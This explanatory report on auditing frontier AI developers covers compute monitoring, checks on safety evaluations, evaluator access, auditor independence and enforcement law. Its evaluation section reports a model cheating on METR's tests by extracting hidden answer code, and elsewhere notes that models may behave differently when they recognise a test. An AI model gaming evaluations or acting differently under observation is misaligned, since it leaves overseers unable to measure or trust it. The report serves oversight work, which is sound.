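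*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a developer's data centre and the outside world. A device would record the time and fingerprint of everything that goes in or out, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. The proposal is only an outline, and it does not establish whether the declared work follows the rules.

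Splitting a run between sites makes it harder to notice. If Developer A rented 2,500 chips from each of eight suppliers, each supplier would see about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below even the EU threshold, although the whole run is more than six times that threshold. If suppliers had to report only jobs above the threshold, none of them would report the run. To detect it, the regulator would need suppliers to report smaller jobs too, and would have to add them up for each developer and its affiliates.

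The sites would also have to exchange data during training. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that training normally requires. They warn that better methods of distributed training could weaken such limits and that governments may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

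Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology. An engineer who helped connect the eight sites would know about the run even if no supplier could recognise it.

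## Checking that safety tests were done and reported properly

Even a complete and accurate training record wouldn't show what a model can do. A regulator depends on safety tests for that, and the hypothetical Developer A runs most of these tests itself. An auditor can judge how far to trust a test result by asking five questions about it.

| Question | Evidence | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
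| Did the test finish before the release decision? | Test log, graders' hours, release approval | An approval that came before the graders could have finished |
| Did testers use the version that users got? | Fingerprints; the tools and instructions the model had | A product with tools that the tested model lacked |
| Did they try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities? | Test settings; transcripts of the model's attempts | Refusals, crashes, attempts cut short |
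| Did they fix the scoring rule beforehand? | Dated grading instructions | A rule that changed after the first results |
| Did the company report every result? | Computing records; a list of planned tests | More runs than results |

### Timing, versions and tools

Dates on a report are easy to get right, so the auditor should also check whether there was enough time between them to do the work. Suppose Developer A's biological test produces 200 long answers, and a specialist needs 15 minutes to grade each one. That is 50 hours of work, or 25 hours for each of two graders. If the model finished answering at 5 p.m. on Monday and the head of safety approved the release at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, he can't have seen the full result.

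A late report is weaker evidence of a problem than a late test. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They may send the AI Office the written report up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim report on time and the office considers them to be acting in good faith.

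Fingerprints show whether the tested and released weights match, but the same weights can do more once the model can search the web or run its own programs. Under the Code, signatories should therefore test a model in the conditions in which they expect people to use it, including with equivalent tools. If a signatory later changes a released model in a way that materially undermines its case for the model's safety, it must finish a new assessment before users get the change. An auditor should compare the list of tools in the test settings with the list in the product and ask about every difference.

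### Whether the testers tried hard enough

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities during testing. It includes finding good instructions, supplying suitable tools and giving the model enough time. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, and a developer that wants to release the model has little reason to correct the testing.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test result. If a model has a 12% chance of success each time it tries a task, and the tries are independent, it will succeed at least once in five tries on about 47% of tasks (1 − 0.88⁵). In practice the increase is usually smaller, because a model that fails a hard task once tends to fail it again. Whether five tries are a fair test depends on the person the developer is worried about. Someone who can recognise a correct answer benefits from all five, while someone who can't may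 follow a wrong one.

Auditors can measure this against the Code, under which signatories should match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. If Developer A is worried about a trained biologist with a few months to spare, testing the model with one two-minute attempt per task is plainly too little. The company's engineers should also look for software faults and refusals that artificially lower the score.

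Auditors can find many of these faults by reading transcripts. Signatories must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and more if it asks. Five will usually reveal a widespread fault. If a broken tool spoiled 60 of the 200 tasks, five samples would have about an 84% chance of including at least one of them. If it spoiled only 10, the chance would be about 23%, and the office would need 50 samples for a chance of about 95%. The office should ask for more samples whenever a score is close to a limit.

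The auditor should also check whether the test was in the model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers to a biology test will score too high and look more dangerous than it is. But a model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in a test of its safeguards will look safer than it is, and may still answer them when they are reworded.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

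Graders need to know in advance what counts as a success and how to treat refusals, crashes, half-correct answers and cheating.

Cheating made an enormous difference when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published three estimates in June:

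| How METR counts an attempt that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. If Developer A had promised to hold back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a model with Sol's results would pass if cheating counted as failure but exceed the limit under either of the other rules, even though the transcripts would be the same.

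Under its existing rule, METR could have reported only the 11.3-hour estimate. Instead, it published all three estimates and warned that none was a robust measurement. It judged that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based that judgment on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

That was the right way to report such a result. Fixing the rule for scoring cheats in advance prevents a developer from choosing a convenient one, but it doesn't make the rule correct. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can understate its abilities. Counting cheats as successes can overstate them just as badly. An auditor who finds a lot of cheating should ask the developer to close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. She should also make sure the instructions stay the same,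 since METR believes their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Results that never reach the report

A developer can also mislead by running a valid test several times and reporting only the best result. Suppose Developer A's model has a true success rate of 22%, above its limit of 20%. On a test of 200 tasks, the model has about a 28% chance of scoring 20% or less by luck. If Developer A runs five such tests with fresh tasks, it has about an 80% chance of getting at least one score within the limit.

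The reported test would be genuine, so checking its log wouldn't reveal the problem, and the auditor has to count the tests. If one run takes 4,608 chip-hours and the system that assigns chips to jobs recorded 23,040 for the same test program, Developer A probably ran it five times. There may be an innocent reason, such as four crashes, but Developer A should then be able to produce the crash reports. It could avoid suspicion by giving the regulator a numbered list of planned tests before starting and later accounting for each one.

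Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. A company may also publish results only with its safeguards switched on, which hides what the model could do if someone got around them. Signatories to the European Code must give the AI Office all the results relevant to a model's systemic risks, explain how they scored them, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their tests for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market.

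Outside evaluators can also face limits on what they publish. METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its post on Sol. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a developer with such a right publishes no outside report, a regulator should ask whether an unpublished one exists.

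### Re-running Developer A's test

Repeating a test is the most direct way to check its result, but the second result needs careful interpretation. In January 2028, Developer A releases a new model and reports that a copy with its refusals removed succeeded at 24 of 200 biological tasks (12%), which the company had chosen at random from a large bank. The auditor chooses 50 other tasks at random from the same bank, and the copy succeeds at 12 of them (24%), which is above the 20% limit.

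Each percentage is only an estimate of how the model would do on the whole bank. A common formula gives a range that should contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

| | Successes | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 24 of 200 | 12% | 7.5% to 16.5% |
| Auditor | 12 of 50 | 24% | 12.2% to 35.8% |

The intervals overlap, but two results can still differ by more than chance would easily explain. To check, the auditor compares them directly. She starts by assuming that the true rate was the same in both tests. The best estimate of it is then 36 successes in 250 tasks, or 14.4%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such scores typically varies by chance, is:

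√(0.144 × 0.856 × (1/200 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.056

The observed gap of 0.12 is about 2.2 standard errors. If the true rate were the same, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, so there is good reason to investigate.

An auditor who re-ran 30 honest tests could expect to find about one gap like this, so the result doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that Developer A did something wrong. It also doesn't establish that the model exceeds the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would succeed at 12 or more of 50 tasks about 29% of the time, and the combined estimate of 14.4% is below the limit.

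To find a legal breach, the auditor also has to show that something was wrong with the original test or the report. Developer A promised to hold a release if the model "scores above 20%" on the developer's own test. If it tested the right version properly and got 12%, it kept that promise, even if a better test later gives 24%.

She can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time:

- She repeats Developer A's 200 tasks with the company's own settings and grading. If the score is now close to 24%, the original report is suspect, and she should look for a different model version, uncounted refusals or missing runs.
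- She repeats the same 200 tasks with her own settings. If only this raises the score, her elicitation was better than Developer A's. Whether that matters legally depends on what the framework promises about effort.
- She runs her 50 tasks with Developer A's settings. If the score stays near 24% while the original tasks stay near 12%, her tasks may simply have been easier.
- She gives both sets of answers to graders who don't know which test they came from. If the gap disappears, the two teams had graded differently.

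She also needs more tasks. She might choose 500 new ones, fixing the number in advance so that she can't stop as soon as the score suits her. If the model succeeds at 120, its score is again 24%, but the interval is now 20.3% to 27.7%, which is entirely above the limit. If it succeeds at 70, the score is 14% and the interval is 11.0% to 17.0%, which makes chance the most likely explanation for her first result. Grading 500 answers at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours, which is reasonable for such an important release.

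More testing can't settle every case at a reasonable cost. If the true rate were 21%, an interval that excluded the 20% limit would require about 6,400 tasks. A developer can avoid such disputes by leaving a margin below its limit, and signatories to the European Code must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. On a test of 200 tasks, Developer A could hold back any model that scores above 15%, since the top of the interval reaches 20% at roughly that score.

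### What outside evaluators should get

An auditor can't do any of this without the right model, enough information and time. The European Commission's Code sets out what signatories should give outside evaluators:

| | What the evaluators should get |
|---|---|
| Access | The model, including the version with the fewest safeguards if one exists and, as appropriate, its written reasoning and internal calculations |
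| Information | As appropriate, the model's intended behaviour and standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and past results |
| Staff and resources | Enough people, computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering help to find faults that lower the score |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases |

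Evaluators need expertise in the risk as well as in testing. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate and three years' work in the field. Signatories must not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. This protects later tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

The 20 business days are an example of adequate time, not a fixed minimum, so a shorter evaluation isn't automatically a breach. But a signatory has to describe to the AI Office what access and resources its evaluators got, or arrange for the evaluators to do so. This lets the office ask, for example, why five days were enough for a new and difficult test.

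Evaluators have often had less time than this. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Such short tests can reveal obvious problems, but a clean result deserves little confidence.

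If evaluators have more time, the developer may keep changing the model while they work. After 20 business days, they could have thorough results for a version that nobody will use. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the time on a nearly finished version and the last few days repeating the most important tasks on the final version. If the developer changes the model after that, the evaluators repeat those tasks.

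### Interface-only testing and deeper access

Most outside evaluators work through an interface. They send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access and distinguish it from two deeper kinds:

| Access | What evaluators can do | Main weakness or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Question the model, including versions without safeguards, and read its answers | Results depend heavily on how well the evaluators ask |
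| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model on their own examples | These values can reveal design secrets |
| White-box | Also see and change the model's internal calculations and test its safety filters directly | The greatest risk that someone copies the design or even the weights |

Deeper access can save time as well as reveal more. If a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30%, an evaluator with grey-box access can read that figure directly. An evaluator with only an interface would have to ask the question many times and count the correct answers.

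METR had unusually good access to Sol for an interface-only evaluation. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. This still counts as black-box access in the classification above, and METR couldn't examine the model's internal calculations.

Whether testing a model through an interface is enough depends on the result. One convincing success proves that the model can do a task, and deeper access would not change that. Repeated failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because the evaluators may have prompted it badly. Developer A should therefore offer the deepest access when its case for releasing a model depends on a claim that the model can't do something. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue similarly that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover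 hidden risks.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so an auditor should trust a reassuring score less than the number of tasks alone would justify. Apollo Research (2026) warns that outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control unless they have deeper access.

Developers can give evaluators deeper access by letting them use selected tools through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts and logs of what each evaluator does.

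Giving evaluators more access, information or time can't always make up for a lack of the others. Charnock and colleagues point out that a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input may be very hard to find through an interface, even for evaluators who have the complete training data. Evaluators given white-box access for only three days would have little time to use it.

### Signed results and mathematical proofs

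Developer A may not want to show its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may not want to show Developer A her test questions. Sealed hardware, the same kind of protected computing that can check training, offers a way around this. A test might run as follows:

1. Developer A and the auditor agree on the test program and record its fingerprint.
2. Developer A sends the encrypted weights to the protected part of the computer, and the auditor sends her encrypted questions. Neither can read what the other has sent.
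3. The program runs the test and grades the answers.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the program, questions and weights.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the weights' fingerprint with that of the released model.

This would have exposed Developer A's mistake in April 2027, when it tested one file and released another. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for governments that want to test each other's models. Some Nvidia AI chips already support this kind of protected computing.

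A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same score without anyone trusting a chip maker, but proving the score on a biological test with long answers would take far more computation than the short texts on which Liang and colleagues tried their system required. The proof also covers only what a computer calculates, so if a biologist grades the answers, someone still has to check the grading.

Charnock and colleagues expect both methods will probably have to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale. Sealed hardware still requires everyone involved to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient for a test that lasts several days.

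Even with perfect technology, proof that a test ran doesn't show that the test was good. Developer A could limit every answer to 50 words, when a useful one needs 500, and still obtain a valid signed statement that its released model scored 12% on 200 questions. The statement would also be valid if Developer A ran the test five times and submitted only the lowest score, or if the questions had little to do with biological weapons.

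Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing AI models so immature that many important properties may stay hard to verify even if engineers solve the security problems. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore pay a specialist to read the test questions and transcripts before it pays for a cryptographic proof of the score.

Signed tests would be most useful for questions the auditor has written herself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, not just confirm the ones a company has chosen. With sealed hardware, an auditor could use the same questions on several developers' models without any developer learning them in advance. She would still have to agree on the program with each company, and a developer could reasonably ask for an independent biologist to confirm that the questions were fair.

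## Keeping the auditors independent and competent

If an auditor discovers that the invented Developer A ran a test five times and reported only the best result, the auditor still has to decide whether to include that in the audit report. In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay the auditor, so an audit firm that writes a critical report could lose its client.

Suppose an audit firm earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $1 million. If a critical report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the firm $400,000 on average. Suppose also that a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost the firm $5 million in fines and lost clients. The expected penalty is then $250,000, so lying is cheaper. Honesty becomes cheaper if the chance of discovery rises above 8%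 ($400,000 ÷ $5 million), or if the developer can't dismiss its auditor.

Few auditors would make this calculation consciously, but research on credit ratings suggests that such incentives matter. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one of which charged the companies while the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

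### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms, which visited in three seasons to measure water and air pollution.

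On paper, the rules limited a firm to auditing the same plant for three years in a row, required its teams to have scientific qualifications, and let the regulator strike it off for false reports. But plants that disclosed a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

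The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
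- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect repeat readings. The dust figures in the table are for fine particles from boiler chimneys.

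| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in that range according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the dust limit, while the repeat checks found 59% above it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

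About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower on average under the new system. Water pollution fell clearly, but the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The average effect also depended heavily on a few extreme readings, and fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1%.

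The experiment is strong evidence that the new system as a whole made auditors more honest. It can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

### What carries over to a few developers

The most useful lesson for AI may be that Gujarat's old safeguards achieved little. Auditors had to be qualified, had to rotate and could be removed, but nobody routinely repeated their work.

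Regulators can also check whether an audit's price is too low to cover the necessary work. In the earlier examples, checking 299 access records took about 100 hours and grading 500 test answers took 125. At an assumed $300 an hour, those two tasks alone would cost $67,500. If an auditor offers to do the whole audit for $40,000, the regulator should ask what work the auditor plans to leave out.

Random assignment is harder with so few firms. Suppose three firms are competent to audit Developer A, but one designed Developer A's approval software and another is bidding for its consulting work. These conflicts of interest leave only one firm to assign. Assignment can still stop Developer A from rejecting a strict auditor, but Developer A can predict which firm it will get.

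The regulator would also do better to recheck part of every audit than to repeat whole audits at random. If it repeats each of five yearly audits with a probability of 20%, there is a 33% chance that it repeats none. Developer A's four releases a year involve 24 claims, so the regulator could draw five at random after receiving the report and check the auditor's findings on them against the original evidence. If the auditor had invented half of the 24 findings, there would be a 98% chance of drawing at least one of them. If only one finding were false, the chance would be 21%.

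Honest testers of the same AI model may differ more in their results than honest technicians measuring the same chimney. A model's answers can even depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models tended to give more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to AI lab employees. The effects were small on average. A bonus for matching test scores could therefore penalise an auditor who was better at bringing out the model's abilities. It would be safer to reward accuracy only on matters such as dates, fingerprints and the number of tests.

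Plant owners in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Without penalties, better audits might have had little effect on pollution.

### How American accountancy checks its auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Each year it inspects every firm with at least 100 such clients, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. Inspectors select some finished audits, mostly by risk and a few at random, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The firm can challenge the draft findings, and the PCAOB must then publish a report.

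A "Part I.A deficiency" means that the auditor didn't have sufficient evidence when it signed. PCAOB (2026) cautions that such a finding doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are materially wrong. Deficiency rates for the four largest firms come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*:

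| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In 2025 the rates were 5% for Deloitte and for Ernst & Young (EY), 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. They were much higher for the next two firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, down from more than 75% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors choose mainly risky audits, so these rates don't describe all audits.

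The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit profession's own association, treats the latest fall in deficiency rates as evidence of meaningful progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is more sceptical. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024, and then to 5%. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the four firms' combined improvement in 2025.

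The post suggests that the inspectors' superiors may have removed findings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025, but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks. The post describes this explanation as speculative. The odds rule out luck, but they don't show whether audits improved, inspections became more lenient, or the PCAOB chose different audits to inspect.

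Whichever explanation is right, the body that inspects auditors needs protection from political pressure too. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, but the SEC still cut its budget. Canadian Accountant reports that the budget fell by 9% and staffing by about 5%. An inspector of AI auditors could make hidden interference harder by publishing how it chose each audit to inspect and how many draft findings it later dropped.

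### California's registry and its voluntary credential

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. *AB 1405*, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires anyone who performs a "covered AI audit" to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor must describe its methods to the agency and state in every report what it couldn't assess. It must also keep its reports and supporting evidence for at least 10 years.

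The act bans several conflicts of interest. Auditors can't evaluate systems they designed or operated for the client, and individual auditors can't seek a job with the client during the audit. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if they worked on its subject for the client in the previous 12 months. An early draft banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final text allows them to start looking for a job there the day after finishing.

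Under the act, reasonable payment from the audited company isn't by itself a conflict of interest, and nothing stops the company from choosing its auditor. The agency may investigate after someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the registry. But the act doesn't set up routine inspections or repeat checks, or require auditors to send their reports to the state. Its safeguards therefore resemble Gujarat's old system more than the new one. It does protect audit staff who report violations by their own firm, which could expose some bad audits.

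The second law creates a voluntary credential. Under CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency can designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risks as "independent verification organizations". Companies may pay these auditors market rates for an assessment, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation over problems such as conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

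Neither law requires any developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to choose one. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed standards identified under the law as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. An earlier version would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

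On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought several deadlines forward. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives two different dates for the registry.

| | Date in the laws | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the governor on placing credentialed auditors inside frontier developers | None | 16 November 2026 |
| Criteria for the voluntary credential | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
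| Registry opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 May or 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Illinois's SB 315 requires the audit that California leaves optional. The auditor must be an independent third party and follow generally accepted auditing standards, which in accountancy include independence from the client. California's act is more specific about self-review and former employees. The two approaches would complement each other, since a developer could hire a firm from California's registry for its Illinois audit. But California must state on the registry that a listing is not an endorsement, so Illinois regulators shouldn't treat a listing as proof of independence.

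### Four ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | Quick to set up; the company can look for the right expertise | The auditor can lose the client by being strict |
| A common fund pays, but the company chooses | The auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result | The company can still shop for a lenient auditor |
| The regulator assigns the auditor, and a common fund pays | The company can neither dismiss the auditor nor bargain over the fee | Few firms to assign; bribes and the hope of later work remain |
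| Public staff do the audit | No commercial client; legal powers of access | Needs specialists on public salaries; political pressure |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depend on each other. Paying auditors from a central fund achieves little if plants can still look for a favourable auditor. Assigning auditors at random isn't enough if the fee doesn't cover the work. Even a better-paid auditor may take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings.

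For frontier AI, the best arrangement is probably a mixture in which developers pay into a fund, the regulator assigns an auditor without conflicts of interest, and a small public team rechecks part of every audit. If six developers each needed a $1 million audit every year and the rechecks added 20%, the fund would need $7.2 million a year. Even if each developer earned only $500 million a year, the level at which the Illinois duty applies, that would be 0.24% of their combined revenue. Illinois would probably have to change its law, because under the current act, the developer hires the auditor.

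Until then, rechecking part of each audit would be the most valuable addition, because it would raise the chance of catching a faulty audit even while the company chooses and pays its auditor.

### Too few qualified people

There is no official count of qualified AI auditors. According to Mondaq, California is the first state to regulate who may do such audits, so its registry should give a first indication. But the registry's count may include unqualified firms, because AB 1405 doesn't require firms to pass an exam.

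The available evidence suggests a shortage of qualified auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. For Developer A, that would mean people who understand model training, biology, security and the release software. The METR team at Anthropic has six people, and Apollo plans to send six to OpenAI, so these two developers alone would occupy twelve specialists.

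Conflict-of-interest rules further reduce the supply of qualified auditors. Under AB 1405, an organisation that helped Developer A design its biological test can't audit that test, although it may understand the test better than anyone else. The rule is worthwhile because people are poor judges of their own mistakes, but developers and regulators should decide early which specialists will advise and which will audit.

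Public auditing capacity is mostly at the proposal stage. Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a public auditing body might need hundreds of employees. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law gives an existing agency the smaller task of convening working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

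For comparison, the PCAOB's levy raises $306 million a year, according to Canadian Accountant. Checking the auditors of a few AI developers would cost far less, but a state can't do it with a registry website alone.

The governor's order raises the possibility of placing private auditors inside developers, but that wouldn't increase the number of auditors. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and rotating them to prevent it would take even more auditors.

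### Whether mandatory audits come too early

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's account of a legislative hearing. It warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The trade groups that opposed the Illinois audit clause made a similar argument. If the law requires audits before anyone knows how to do them well, auditors may do little more than check that documents exist.

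Supporters reply that a profession develops standards by doing the work. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told the same hearing that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts and called AB 1405 "a good first step".

The Gujarat experiment is evidence against both sides. The state had established methods for measuring pollution and a standard format for reports, but auditors still invented readings, so waiting for such standards would not have prevented empty audits. Practice alone hadn't improved the system either, since it had been running for 13 years when the experiment began. Reports became more accurate after the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and started repeating the auditors' measurements.

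American accounting has much older standards, but the quality of its audits is still uneven. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 across all the firms it inspected, and the rate for the four largest firms more than doubled between 2020 and 2022.

A narrow audit like the one in Illinois is less likely to become a box-ticking exercise, because a second auditor can recheck most of its findings. The risk is greater for a mandatory yearly judgment on whether safeguards work well enough.

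Opponents also fear that mandatory audits will protect established companies, because small competitors can less easily afford them. In Illinois, this objection is weak for developers, because only those with more than $500 million in revenue must be audited. A $1 million audit would cost them less than 0.2% of their revenue.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules as meeting its independence and reporting standards, while new specialist firms must meet the standards listed in the act. Accounting firms have experience with evidence and conflicts of interest, but that doesn't qualify them to judge a biological test. The act requires registered auditors other than these accountants to assign a team with the necessary expertise. California's agency could use its rulemaking power to make clear that accountants need specialists too.

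Illinois regulators could use the first audits to develop better standards. For example, if two auditors disagree about whether a week of extra training was a "material deviation", the state could publish the question and its answer, with the company's secrets removed, before the next year's audits begin.

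## From a suspected breach to a penalty

An auditor can report that the hypothetical Developer A released a model it hadn't tested, but only a public authority can fine the company or take the model off the market. The authority's powers depend heavily on which law it is enforcing.

### What the laws let regulators do

The table is based on the state statutes and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission runs these cases. The size of European fines comes from PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The table covers only powers in the AI laws themselves.

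| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who seeks the main penalty | The Commission, by its own decision | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court |
| Demand documents | Yes | No | No, though the new office can write reporting rules | Only the redacted audit report |
| Test the model | Yes, with access up to an employee's level | No | No | No |
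| Enter premises | Not under the rules for models | No | No | No |
| Restrict or recall the model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | Not applicable | Not applicable | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

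No state act gives officials a right to enter a developer's premises. An unannounced visit to Developer A would therefore need new legislation, the company's consent or a court's help.

European officials may be able to inspect a developer's sites if it also sells a product built on its own model, such as a chatbot. The AI Office then has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which include such inspections, according to Orrick (2024). But these powers concern the product, so the developer could object if officials used an inspection to investigate how it had trained the model.

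Older state laws generally let state attorneys general demand documents during an investigation, and once they sue, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. Both methods are slower than a surprise visit and warn the company.

In Illinois, a private auditor will see more than the state does. The auditor gets unredacted materials, but under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the developer gives the authorities only a redacted report, even if they ask for access. The act also exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public disclosure, so legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one by other means.

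Another gap in the three state acts is that they place some duties on smaller frontier developers, but their penalty clauses apply only to "large" developers. If the invented Developer C, with $420 million in revenue, hid a critical safety incident, it would break the law but face no fine under these acts.

### Following one case

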